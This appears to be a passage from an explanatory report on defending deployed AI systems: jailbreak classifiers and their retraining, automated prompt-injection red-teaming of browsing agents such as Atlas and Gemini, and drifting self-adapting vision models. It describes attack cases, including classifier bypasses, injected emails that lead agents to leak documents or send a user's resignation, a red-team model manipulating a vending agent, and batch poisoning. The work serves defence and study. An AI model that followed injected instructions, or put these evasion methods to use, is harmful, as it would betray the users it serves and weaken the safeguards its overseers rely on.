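The final design takes about 40 times less compute to run than the one in the second row. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1% of what the main model uses. At a million messages a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals a day, some of which are presumably real attacks. The rate is often compared with the original system's 0.38%, and most of that improvement came before the new designs, since the researchers' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%.

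The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs combined had eight serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that judging questions and answers together helps. The comparison is still rough because the questions, payments and main models varied.

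In 1,700 hours of attacks on the final design, nobody found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in the required detail. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Hours of human work, a common measure of a safeguard's strength, become less meaningful as attackers automate more of the search.

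### Fable 5 in the summer of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that covered cybersecurity as well as biology. Researchers at Amazon bypassed the cybersecurity safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

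Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 19 days without service included a review with the government and other partners, so they are a poor estimate of how long the retraining took.

The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic did not publish a figure for new variations, and the 2024 benchmark found retraining much less effective against those. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the researchers considered both extraordinarily strong.

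The fix also made the model flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. That drawback may have been large relative to the risk from this particular jailbreak, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

Disagreement about severity makes it harder to decide which reported jailbreaks to fix quickly. In another case reported by SecurityWeek, an AI researcher posted what seemed to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the post showed the model continuing after verbally refusing, and that the researcher had not defeated the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks.

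Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level, regardless of the other factors. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it, which is sensible when underestimating a jailbreak could be much worse than overestimating it. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

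#### Retraining to block less

Retraining can also correct a classifier that blocks too much. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the company could not yet distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones reliably enough. Blocked questions went to a less capable model, so users usually got a weaker answer instead of none.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly reach Fable 5, but the classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design.

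Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and professional research requests, but it gives no numbers. Those numbers would be useful because blocking less is the easiest way to reduce false alarms.

A later version, Fable 5.1, was more capable at cyberattacks, so Anthropic widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 nevertheless has fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic also reports that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak at the highest severity level.

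### Attacks that nobody reports

Rapid response can't start until the developers know about a jailbreak, and a skilled attacker who finds one has good reason to keep it secret. Even if retraining takes only 40 minutes, the attack could go unnoticed for a year before retraining begins.

Peng and colleagues hope that most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use techniques similar to those of malicious users. Anthropic similarly argues that to benefit from a private jailbreak, an attacker would have to find it well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists did, or buy it from someone who sells only to buyers who won't report it. Anthropic considers both unlikely.

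This argument is plausible for techniques that many people are likely to discover, but less convincing for an attack that takes rare expertise. It also depends on the bounty being large enough. Anthropic estimates that a skilled attacker needs about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak, so the top payment works out to $520 an hour. If criminals would pay much more, some finders will sell to them instead. Anthropic therefore watches black-market prices and says it may raise its payments.

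Developers can monitor conversations afterwards without relying on anyone's goodwill. But a monitor trained on the same examples as the blocking classifier may well miss the same attacks, much as Waymo's critic may share its driver's mistakes. Developers can also search for attacks before outsiders use them.

### Harm from a single success

Even a quick fix comes after someone has used the attack. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate when one harmful answer can directly cause great damage. They expect it to work better when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs the model's help for a long time.

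Anthropic's reply is that weapons development belongs to the last group. It expects someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, during which the jailbreak might stop working. In May 2025, it predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in five to ten. The share of days is roughly

(days from publication to repair) / (average days between new public jailbreaks).

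If a repair takes five days, the prediction implies that a new jailbreak appears at most once every 25 to 50 days. Halving the repair time would halve the exposure.

How much protection this gives depends heavily on how long the attacker needs access. Suppose new jailbreaks appear at random, every 50 days on average, and each works for five days. An attacker who needs two months of continuous help will keep losing access, but one who needs a single afternoon can wait for a jailbreak that works. The chance that at least one will work at some point in the next 100 days is 1 − e^(−105/50), or about 88%.

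An attacker might quickly get a detailed plan from the model and then carry it out over months without it. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, though it admits some uncertainty, and says its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help.

Some evidence suggests that a jailbreak doesn't give easy access to everything a classifier blocks. In a public challenge with an early classifier, 339 people got past it on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Those who had got past it on seven still needed at least three more hours for the last.

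Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks that could get past earlier classifiers. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the main model scored 74% normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. The large difference between the attacks suggests, as the researchers point out, that people may find others that do less damage to the answers.

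A safety margin, in which the classifier also blocks a wide band of harmless requests, offers further protection. The first jailbreaks to get through may reach only those requests, so developers can repair the weakness before anyone extends it to dangerous ones. Anthropic believes this describes the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026. The margin helps only if someone reports these minor jailbreaks, and it causes false alarms for ordinary users.

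When a single answer could cause harm, developers probably need protections in place before the attack. They can withhold the capability from the public version, limit it to vetted users, or send every doubtful request to a weaker model. Rapid response can then fix failures in those protections.

### Protecting the retraining data

Rapid response trains a safeguard on material from attackers, which exposes it to data poisoning. *Rapid Poison* (2026) showed that such a retraining pipeline can be poisoned. Developers can reduce the risk by checking where training data came from, testing on data kept separate from the pipeline, and having people review the result before release.

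Developers should record where each training example came from, including the original report behind every generated variant and the model that generated it. If a report later looks suspicious, they can remove everything derived from it and rebuild the classifier in less than an hour. They can also limit how many examples come from any one source, because a single report expanded into 1,000 examples has a lot of influence on the classifier, which is especially risky if nobody knows who sent it.

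The held-out test set should come from trusted sources separate from the reports used for training, and it should include both known attacks and harmless messages on many subjects. If it came from the same reports, it might contain the same planted examples, and a classifier damaged by them could still pass.

For one set of tests, Cunningham and colleagues held out about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work had never been used in training. But they also used these exchanges to choose how much weight to give each classifier in a combination, which makes the resulting scores slightly too high. Equal weights worked almost as well for the best combination, so the effect there was probably small. A release gate needs data that developers have not used for any such choice, and they should replace that data from time to time, because repeated testing on the same data gradually fits the classifier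 to it.

Before release, people can read a sample of the variants and look closely at whatever changed, since they can't read thousands after every attack. One practical way to find changes is to run the new classifier silently alongside the old one on the same live traffic. Reviewers then examine messages on which the two disagree, including messages the old one blocked and the new one would allow. They should also check rare subjects separately.

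The original jailbreak remains usable while the classifier is being retrained and reviewed. A temporary rule, like the fixed patterns that security products use against known attacks, can block it in the meantime, so reviewers don't have to rush to approve the new classifier.

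## Continual attack testing of a web-browsing agent

Developers can build their own attacker, run it continually and repair the weaknesses it finds, rather than wait for someone to report a new attack. OpenAI does this for Atlas, a web browser it launched in October 2025. In Atlas's agent mode, ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types for the user.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in content an agent reads, to make the agent serve the attacker instead of the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks the agent to summarize unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward tax documents to a stranger. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user here is the victim and may never see the malicious text.

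Real products have had this weakness. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, a vulnerability identified in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025 let a crafted email extract confidential data without the user clicking anything.

Indirect prompt injection works because current models do not perfectly distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted data. In the Google DeepMind report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models were sometimes easier to attack because they were better at following instructions of any kind.

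Nobody can list all the possible attacks. The malicious text can arrive in an attachment, a calendar invitation, a forum post or any web page, and the attacker can word it in endless ways. The attacker's goal can be anything the agent can do in a browser, from sending money to deleting files. Adaptive stress testing ranks failures by how likely they are to happen by chance, but that ranking is of little use here because attackers will choose whatever works.

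### The loop around Atlas

OpenAI's attacker is itself a language model, trained by reinforcement learning, so it is rewarded when an attack succeeds. The loop runs as follows.

1. *Search.* The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which shows how the agent would respond. The attacker revises the draft several times before settling on a final version.
2. *Retrain.* Successful attacks become training data, from which the agent learns to ignore such instructions and carry on with the user's task. Developers give priority to attacks that the agent currently fails to resist.
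3. *Repair the surroundings.* A successful attack may also expose a weakness in the monitoring, the agent's standing instructions or another safeguard.
4. *Repeat.* The attacker goes to work on the updated agent.

The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which is much more useful to the attacker than a pass-or-fail result. Outsiders cannot see that reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over them.

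OpenAI reports that the attacker could get the agent to carry out harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps, and that some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in human testing or outside reports. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the CEO. A new class of attacks found this way led to a security update that reached all Atlas users by December 2025. OpenAI does not report attack success rates from before or after the update, so it is hard to tell how much the update helped.

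OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained alongside a varied group of defender models. The attacker earns a reward for causing a failure, while the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. Without the requirement to complete the task, a defender could resist every attack by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

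In one comparison, GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios unlike those it had trained on, while human testers succeeded in 13%. It also attacked a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

### Google's repeated tests of Gemini

Google has run automated attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. In the published tests, each simulated conversation contains a private detail, such as a passport number. The user asks for something routine, like a summary of the latest email, and the content the agent retrieves includes an attack. The attack succeeds only if the agent uses a tool to pass on the correct private detail.

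The researchers use three methods to search for a text that works across many conversations, then test each method's result on conversations not used in the search. If one text works on almost everyone, an attacker can send it to thousands of people. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one method succeeded in over 70% of test conversations in every scenario. Finding a highly successful text could cost less than $10.

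Shi and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful attacks, each paired with a safe response that completed the user's request. They included the email tool in the training but not the calendar tool, to see whether resistance to attacks would carry over to it. New searches for attacks on Gemini 2.5 gave the following success rates for stealing a passport number.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
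|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| B, ordinary language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| C, random characters | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, and some of the resistance carried over to the calendar. But an attacker can choose the best method, and for method A the calendar was almost as vulnerable as before. Google found that the training caused no noticeable loss of general ability.

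A simple warning worked better than retraining in this scenario. When the researchers followed the retrieved content with an instruction not to reveal private information, method A succeeded against the calendar only 10.8% of the time, even with the older Gemini 2.0. Combining the warning with Gemini 2.5 reduced this to 6.2%. One drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning would do worse against longer attacks than in their simple tests, where the attacker needs only one extra action.

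### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

Before running the new searches, Google tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 but succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped testing there.

The 18% and the 94.6% are not directly comparable, because the 18% is an average over many attacks, five tools and several kinds of private data, while the 94.6% is the best result for one tool and one kind of data. Still, the difference illustrates a general problem with testing on a fixed set of attacks. The set contains attacks that worked on some earlier system, so a defence can score well by disrupting those particular attacks. Real attackers try something else when a defence stops them, and they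 need only one attack that works.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power and did not study how hard each defence was to break. A defence that failed the test might therefore still stop an attacker with less time or money.

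An adaptive search can also make a defence look safer than it is. Google tried three search methods against eight defences, and in eight of the 24 combinations, old attacks worked better than new ones developed against that defence. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the search misleading feedback without making the model much safer. It makes sense to test with both old and new attacks and use whichever result is worse for the defence.

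### What the latest success rates mean

OpenAI separates direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. Only indirect injections fit the definition used here. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct injections, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that it failed on 3.77% of indirect ones.

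| Model | Failures on indirect injections in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.20% |

The Astra figure comes from its system card, where OpenAI also says it has retired two older injection tests because recent models score too close to perfect on them. The last two figures are less certain because Cross takes them from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's report. If they are right, the improvement in Astra did not extend to the rest of the GPT-6 family.

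Astra failed about one-eighteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI measured this with automated tests it had introduced for GPT-5.6, and it trained Astra with the same general approach. Reusing these tests makes the two models comparable, but it also makes the tests more like a fixed benchmark. Training a new attacker against Astra from scratch would be a harder test, and closer to what Google did with Gemini 2.5.

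An average of 0.21% could also mean either that every attack works about once in 480 attempts or that one attack in 480 works every time. The second is much more dangerous, because an attacker who finds that attack can use it on everybody.

As TechRepublic notes, these percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use, which also depends on how often agents encounter attacks. Suppose that agents open ten million pages a day and one page in 100,000 contains an injection. At a success rate of 0.21%, one attack would succeed about every five days. If attackers found a text that worked half the time and put it on all the malicious pages, 50 attacks would succeed every day, even though the agent had not changed.

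Companies use different attacks in their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* lists results on a common benchmark from May 2026. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% against OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies have released newer models since. The security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks have succeeded against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

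### Attacks the loop does not find

The loop makes attacks found by its own attacker less likely to succeed, but it provides little evidence about attacks that the attacker can't find. Even known attacks can still work some of the time. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct attacks whose success rate against GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more. The rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10%, but even a rate near 10% would give someone who can try repeatedly a good chance of succeeding.

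OpenAI acknowledges that attacks that use images or develop over several exchanges still need human testers, according to gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*. In June 2026, six months after OpenAI described its loop, the security company LayerX got past the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas, according to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026). *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that all six tools LayerX tested leaked data and that most of their makers had not yet fixed the problem.

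GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, but people may have succeeded in some scenarios where GPT-Red failed. The loop would have missed any attacks that only people found, so developers would learn more from a count of those attacks than from the two totals.

Testing with an attacker that played no part in training also helps. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts come from such an attacker. OpenAI also uses separate attackers that adapt over several exchanges, and it counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests too, which is evidence that its resistance is not limited to familiar attacks. But OpenAI built all of these attackers, so they may all miss the same weaknesses.

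The developers reply that the loop can be useful without finding every attack. OpenAI's attacker has access to the agent's private reasoning, uses a lot of computing power and improves as the underlying models do, so it has a good chance of finding many attacks before real attackers do. OpenAI can also give it techniques seen in real attacks. The company compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", so it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Google also considers training necessary but insufficient, and wants further defences around the model.

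This is a reasonable aim, provided developers keep repeating the process. OpenAI says it has used increasingly strong attackers in training every production model since GPT-5.3. It released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra between March and September 2026, about one model every two months. An attacker who finds a new attack just after a release may therefore have weeks to use it, unless OpenAI notices and changes another safeguard sooner.

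### Limiting what a successful attack can do

Since some attacks will succeed, developers also restrict what the agent can do on its own. Atlas is designed to ask the user before certain consequential actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. Fortune (2025) describes two other restrictions. In logged-out mode, the agent cannot access the user's account credentials. Watch Mode is meant to keep users aware and in control when the agent is on sensitive sites.

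These restrictions can help against undiscovered attacks. An agent that is not logged in to the user's email can't forward messages from it, however persuasive the injection is. OpenAI recommends logged-out mode whenever a task does not require an account. It also advises users to give specific instructions, because a request to "take whatever action is needed" leaves more room for an attacker.

Logged-out mode also rules out many of the tasks that make an agent useful. Confirmation works only if people read what they are approving, and someone who has approved 20 harmless emails may not look closely at the next one, so it is better to save confirmations for actions that could do serious damage. TechRepublic recommends requiring them for payments, data exports, credential use, access changes and destructive operations. It also recommends that ordinary program code check every action against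 the user's permissions, which would block unauthorised actions even when an attacker has manipulated the model. This check can't stop an attacker from misusing a permission the user has, such as sending an email, so a person still needs to review the riskiest actions.

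## Vision models that update their own weights while in use

OpenAI and Waymo retrain their models centrally and test each new version before releasing it. Some vision models instead use test-time adaptation, updating their own weights on the same unlabelled images they are classifying. This lets a model respond immediately to a distribution shift its developers did not foresee, such as fog or a scratched lens, because nobody has to collect and label new examples first. However, it also means that a bad update can affect the next image before anyone has tested it.

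### How Tent works

Much of the later work builds on a method from *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020). Tent makes a model more confident by reducing the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability the model gives to class c and the sum covers all classes. Entropy is zero when one class gets all the probability and highest when every class gets the same. Wang and colleagues chose it because confident predictions are more often correct, and because entropy rises as images get more corrupted.

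Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through a network within a standard range. For each feature x, such a layer computes

x′ = γ(x − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, γ is a scale and β is a shift. For each batch of images (64 in the main experiments), Tent does the following.

1. It replaces the μ and σ from training with those of the current batch.
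2. It classifies the images.
3. It moves γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy of those predictions.
4. It keeps the new γ and β for the next batch.

The scales and shifts that Tent updates make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, so updating them takes little compute. All the images in a batch share them, which makes it harder for Tent to make each prediction more certain separately.

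The main test was ImageNet-C, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories with 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow. Tent's error rate was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for replacing only μ and σ and 50.2% for a network trained in advance on deliberately difficult noise. On a harder shift, from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8%.

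### More confidence in a wrong answer

Suppose a model is shown a photo of a wolf and assigns a probability of 0.6 to dog, a common class, and 0.4 to wolf, the correct but rare class. The entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If an update moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to about 0.33 nats. The model has improved by Tent's measure, but it is now much more confident in the wrong answer.

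With two classes, reducing entropy always favours the class that is already ahead. If the first class has probability p, the slope of the entropy is ln((1 − p)/p), which is negative whenever p is above 0.5, so raising p further lowers the entropy. If the leading class is wrong, the model would first have to pass through probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, where entropy peaks at 0.69, to reach the right answer.

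Tent works on average because other images in the batch can still move the shared parameters in a helpful direction. They help less with a rare class such as wolves, because there may be no other wolf in the batch, or in the next thousand batches.

### Collapse and resetting

Early tests of these methods were short. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called CCC with 7.5 million images per run, ten times as many as its predecessor. Each image has two kinds of corruption, and one gradually gives way to another, as when fog turns to rain. The researchers consider a model collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation.

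| Method | Accuracy on easy runs | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New μ and σ only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA is a version of Tent that learns only from fairly confident predictions that differ from the usual ones. EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights, and CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step. RDumb is simply ETA with a full reset to the original weights every 1,000 batches, yet it did best at all three levels.

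ETA had looked stable on the shorter benchmark, where it scored 43.8%. EATA avoided collapse here, but with a vision transformer instead, it scored 38.5% on the medium runs, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. Updating only μ and σ did not cause collapse at any level. That method carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so its errors cannot build up.

Resetting works because the model adapts quickly and deteriorates slowly. ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, so predictions are worse for only a short period after a reset. On the images used for tuning, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000 and 46.4% with one every 2,000.

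A reset also returns the system to weights that its developers have tested, which is useful for safety. But it erases anything the model has learned about a rare event, so the model will be no better at recognizing the next wolf than it was at recognizing the first.

ETA's confidence filter does not prevent the error in the wolf example either. With 1,000 classes, ETA accepts predictions with entropy below 0.4 × ln 1,000, or about 2.76 nats. The wrong prediction had an entropy of 0.67 nats, so it passes the filter.

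### Small batches and uneven classes

Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, examined three conditions that are common in real use and bad for adaptation. In a small batch, μ and σ are unreliable because they are estimated from few images. When a batch mixes several kinds of corruption, no single μ and σ suits them all. When most of the images belong to one class, the statistics are biased towards that class. With Tent, a standard network's accuracy dropped severely once batches had fewer than eight images.

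Networks that normalise each image separately were more stable. But under severe noise, Tent still made one of them assign every image to the same class. The weight updates first became very large and then shrank almost to nothing. A model that is certain of the same class for every image has almost no entropy, which is the quantity Tent minimises.

Niu and colleagues found two warning signs inside the network. Its features began to duplicate one another, and it became biased towards particular classes. The bias grew faster early on, before the full collapse, so operators might be able to use it as an alarm without labels. In a test with uneven classes, penalising both signs during adaptation raised accuracy by 21.9% over an earlier version of the method.

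### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) reran the CCC benchmark with several of them. Some are additions to older methods such as EATA and ROID. ROID, which dates from 2024, keeps mixing the original weights back into the adapted ones.

| Method | Accuracy on easy runs | Medium | Hard |
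|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| PALM (2025) | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| EATA with COME (2025) | 46.7% | 36.6% | 0.8% |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA (2025) | 50.9% | 40.9% | 13.7% |
| ROID with regular resets | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| ROID with adaptive resets (2026) | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The researchers designed the adaptive resets in the last row. Their program measures how strongly each batch's predictions concentrate on a few classes and resets the model when this concentration exceeds its running average. It starts with the layers nearest the output, where the damage tends to begin, and resets more layers when the excess is larger. In a version of the hard runs where each corruption lasted for a random time, regular resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while adaptive resets raised it to 21.6%.

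Lim and colleagues chose their settings using a small held-out part of the hard level, which may have inflated the result there. Even so, the best method misclassified almost four in five of the hard images.

This alarm would also be unlikely to detect the loss of a single rare class. If wolves appear in one image in 10,000, a model that stops recognising them loses at most 0.01 percentage points of accuracy, and its predictions are about as varied as before.

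Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, studied another common safeguard. In methods such as CoTTA, the model that adapts (the student) learns from the predictions of a slower-moving copy (the teacher). After each batch,

new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student.

The original weights' direct share of the teacher after n batches is 0.999ⁿ, which is 37% after 1,000 batches but less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students' weights, so the students' errors return as training targets, creating a feedback loop within a single model.

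The researchers' solution was to freeze the teacher. They tested 40 combinations of four methods, five long benchmarks and two batch sizes. Accuracy was at least one percentage point below that of the unadapted model in 21 combinations with a moving teacher and in three with a frozen one.

The share of images that the original model classified correctly but the adapted model got wrong is a direct measure of catastrophic forgetting. This share grew over time in most experiments with a moving teacher and stayed level with a frozen one. However, a frozen teacher can limit the student's accuracy. On one long benchmark, it cut CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%, still well above the unadapted model's 18.0%.

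With batches of 64, RDumb had the highest average accuracy, 53.3%, compared with 50.4% for the best frozen-teacher method, 36.4% for no adaptation and 17.4% for Tent. With batches of ten, the best frozen-teacher method had the highest average accuracy, 48.8%, compared with 46.2% for RDumb.

### Poisoned batches

When a model adapts to a whole batch, one user's image can change the answer another user gets. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, made a model misclassify a chosen image by putting malicious images in the same batch, without altering the chosen image. On ImageNet-C, they succeeded more than 92% of the time when 5% of the batch was malicious.

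In a simplified example, a feature normally has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so an image with a value of 4 stands out at two standard deviations above the mean. An attacker adds one image with a value of 42 to 19 normal ones, which raises the mean to 4 and the standard deviation to almost 9. After normalisation, the image with a value of 4 has a value of zero, and the feature no longer distinguishes it.

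This attack takes effect within the same batch, whereas poisoning a safeguard's retraining data has no effect until developers release the retrained version, which gives them a chance to catch it. Wu and colleagues found that two measures help defend against the attack. One is to start from a model trained to resist manipulated images, and the other is to blend the batch's statistics with those from training, although relying more on the training statistics presumably also weakens the adaptation.

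The 92% figure is for an attacker who knows the model's current weights and can see the other images in the batch. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) designed attacks under more realistic assumptions, including no access to other users' images. They concluded that adapting models are more robust than earlier work had suggested. The risk is probably greatest for a service that combines strangers' images in one batch, and much smaller for a camera that adapts only to its own images.

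### Language models that train on their inputs

Language models can also update their weights while in use, for instance by training briefly on a user's prompt before answering it, which is a form of test-time training. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) concludes that such training undermines a model's safety guardrails. A plausible reason is that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests depends on its weights, and here the user supplies the data used to update them. The paper cites a 2023 finding that ordinary fine-tuning can compromise a language model's safety even when users do not intend it.

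A separate safeguard classifier with fixed weights would not drift with the main model, unless it relied on the main model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does. Developers could also discard the update after each conversation. This would stop one user's training from affecting the next user, but would not protect against harm within the conversation.

### Should a deployed system keep learning?

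Whether to keep learning after release is also a question for systems that act rather than classify. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that a system trained by reinforcement learning should do so if the world is too complex for it to master in advance and it still receives a trustworthy reward signal. A program that plays checkers perfectly can stop learning because the game has been solved, but most deployed systems do not work on solved problems.

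The world will not stay as it was when a system was trained. The system's own actions change it, as when a recommender alters people's tastes. Outside conditions change, machines wear out, and the people in charge revise their goals. New situations also arise, including black swans.

Some commercial systems learn from the results of their own decisions after deployment. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from whether people accept its suggestions. A new cycle of release and data collection begins every 1.5 to 2 hours. One update made this way reduced the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders learns from the results of its matches and brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

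These are good examples of learning from common events, where feedback is plentiful and a mistake usually means an extra keystroke for a programmer or a few lost minutes for a passenger. The results provide little evidence about rare, serious failures, where there may be one reward signal a year and it may arrive after someone has been hurt.

Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection by arguing that fixed systems are not safe either, because they either get worse as the world changes or need people to step in. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback system that operators can switch to. They also accept that a failing sensor can corrupt the reward.

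The case for frozen, versioned models rests mainly on testing and accountability. If a model handles a million images a day and updates after every 64, it goes through 15,625 versions a day, and nobody can run a serious release gate on each. In a fleet where every car adapted separately, the cars would gradually come to run different software, so a test of one would say less about the others. After an accident, investigators would need the exact weights from that moment to reproduce the failure. (With Tent this is feasible, because so few parameters change, but someone has to plan for it.)

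The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the system itself decides when to retrain, and Cursor's method amounts to a rapid series of new versions. A frozen model also need not stay in service for years. The two sides still disagree about how often a system should change and what has to happen before a change takes effect.

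*Resilient Radio Access Networks* (Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski, 2025) examines unforeseen disasters in mobile networks. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, with each situation weighted by its probability. If a disaster has a probability of one in 100 million per decision and does 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, it adds only 0.0001 of an ordinary mistake to the average. Training therefore does almost nothing to prepare the system for it. The paper proves that the disaster's contribution to the average shrinks to zero along with its probability, and concludes that a system based on statistical learning has to learn during the disaster itself.

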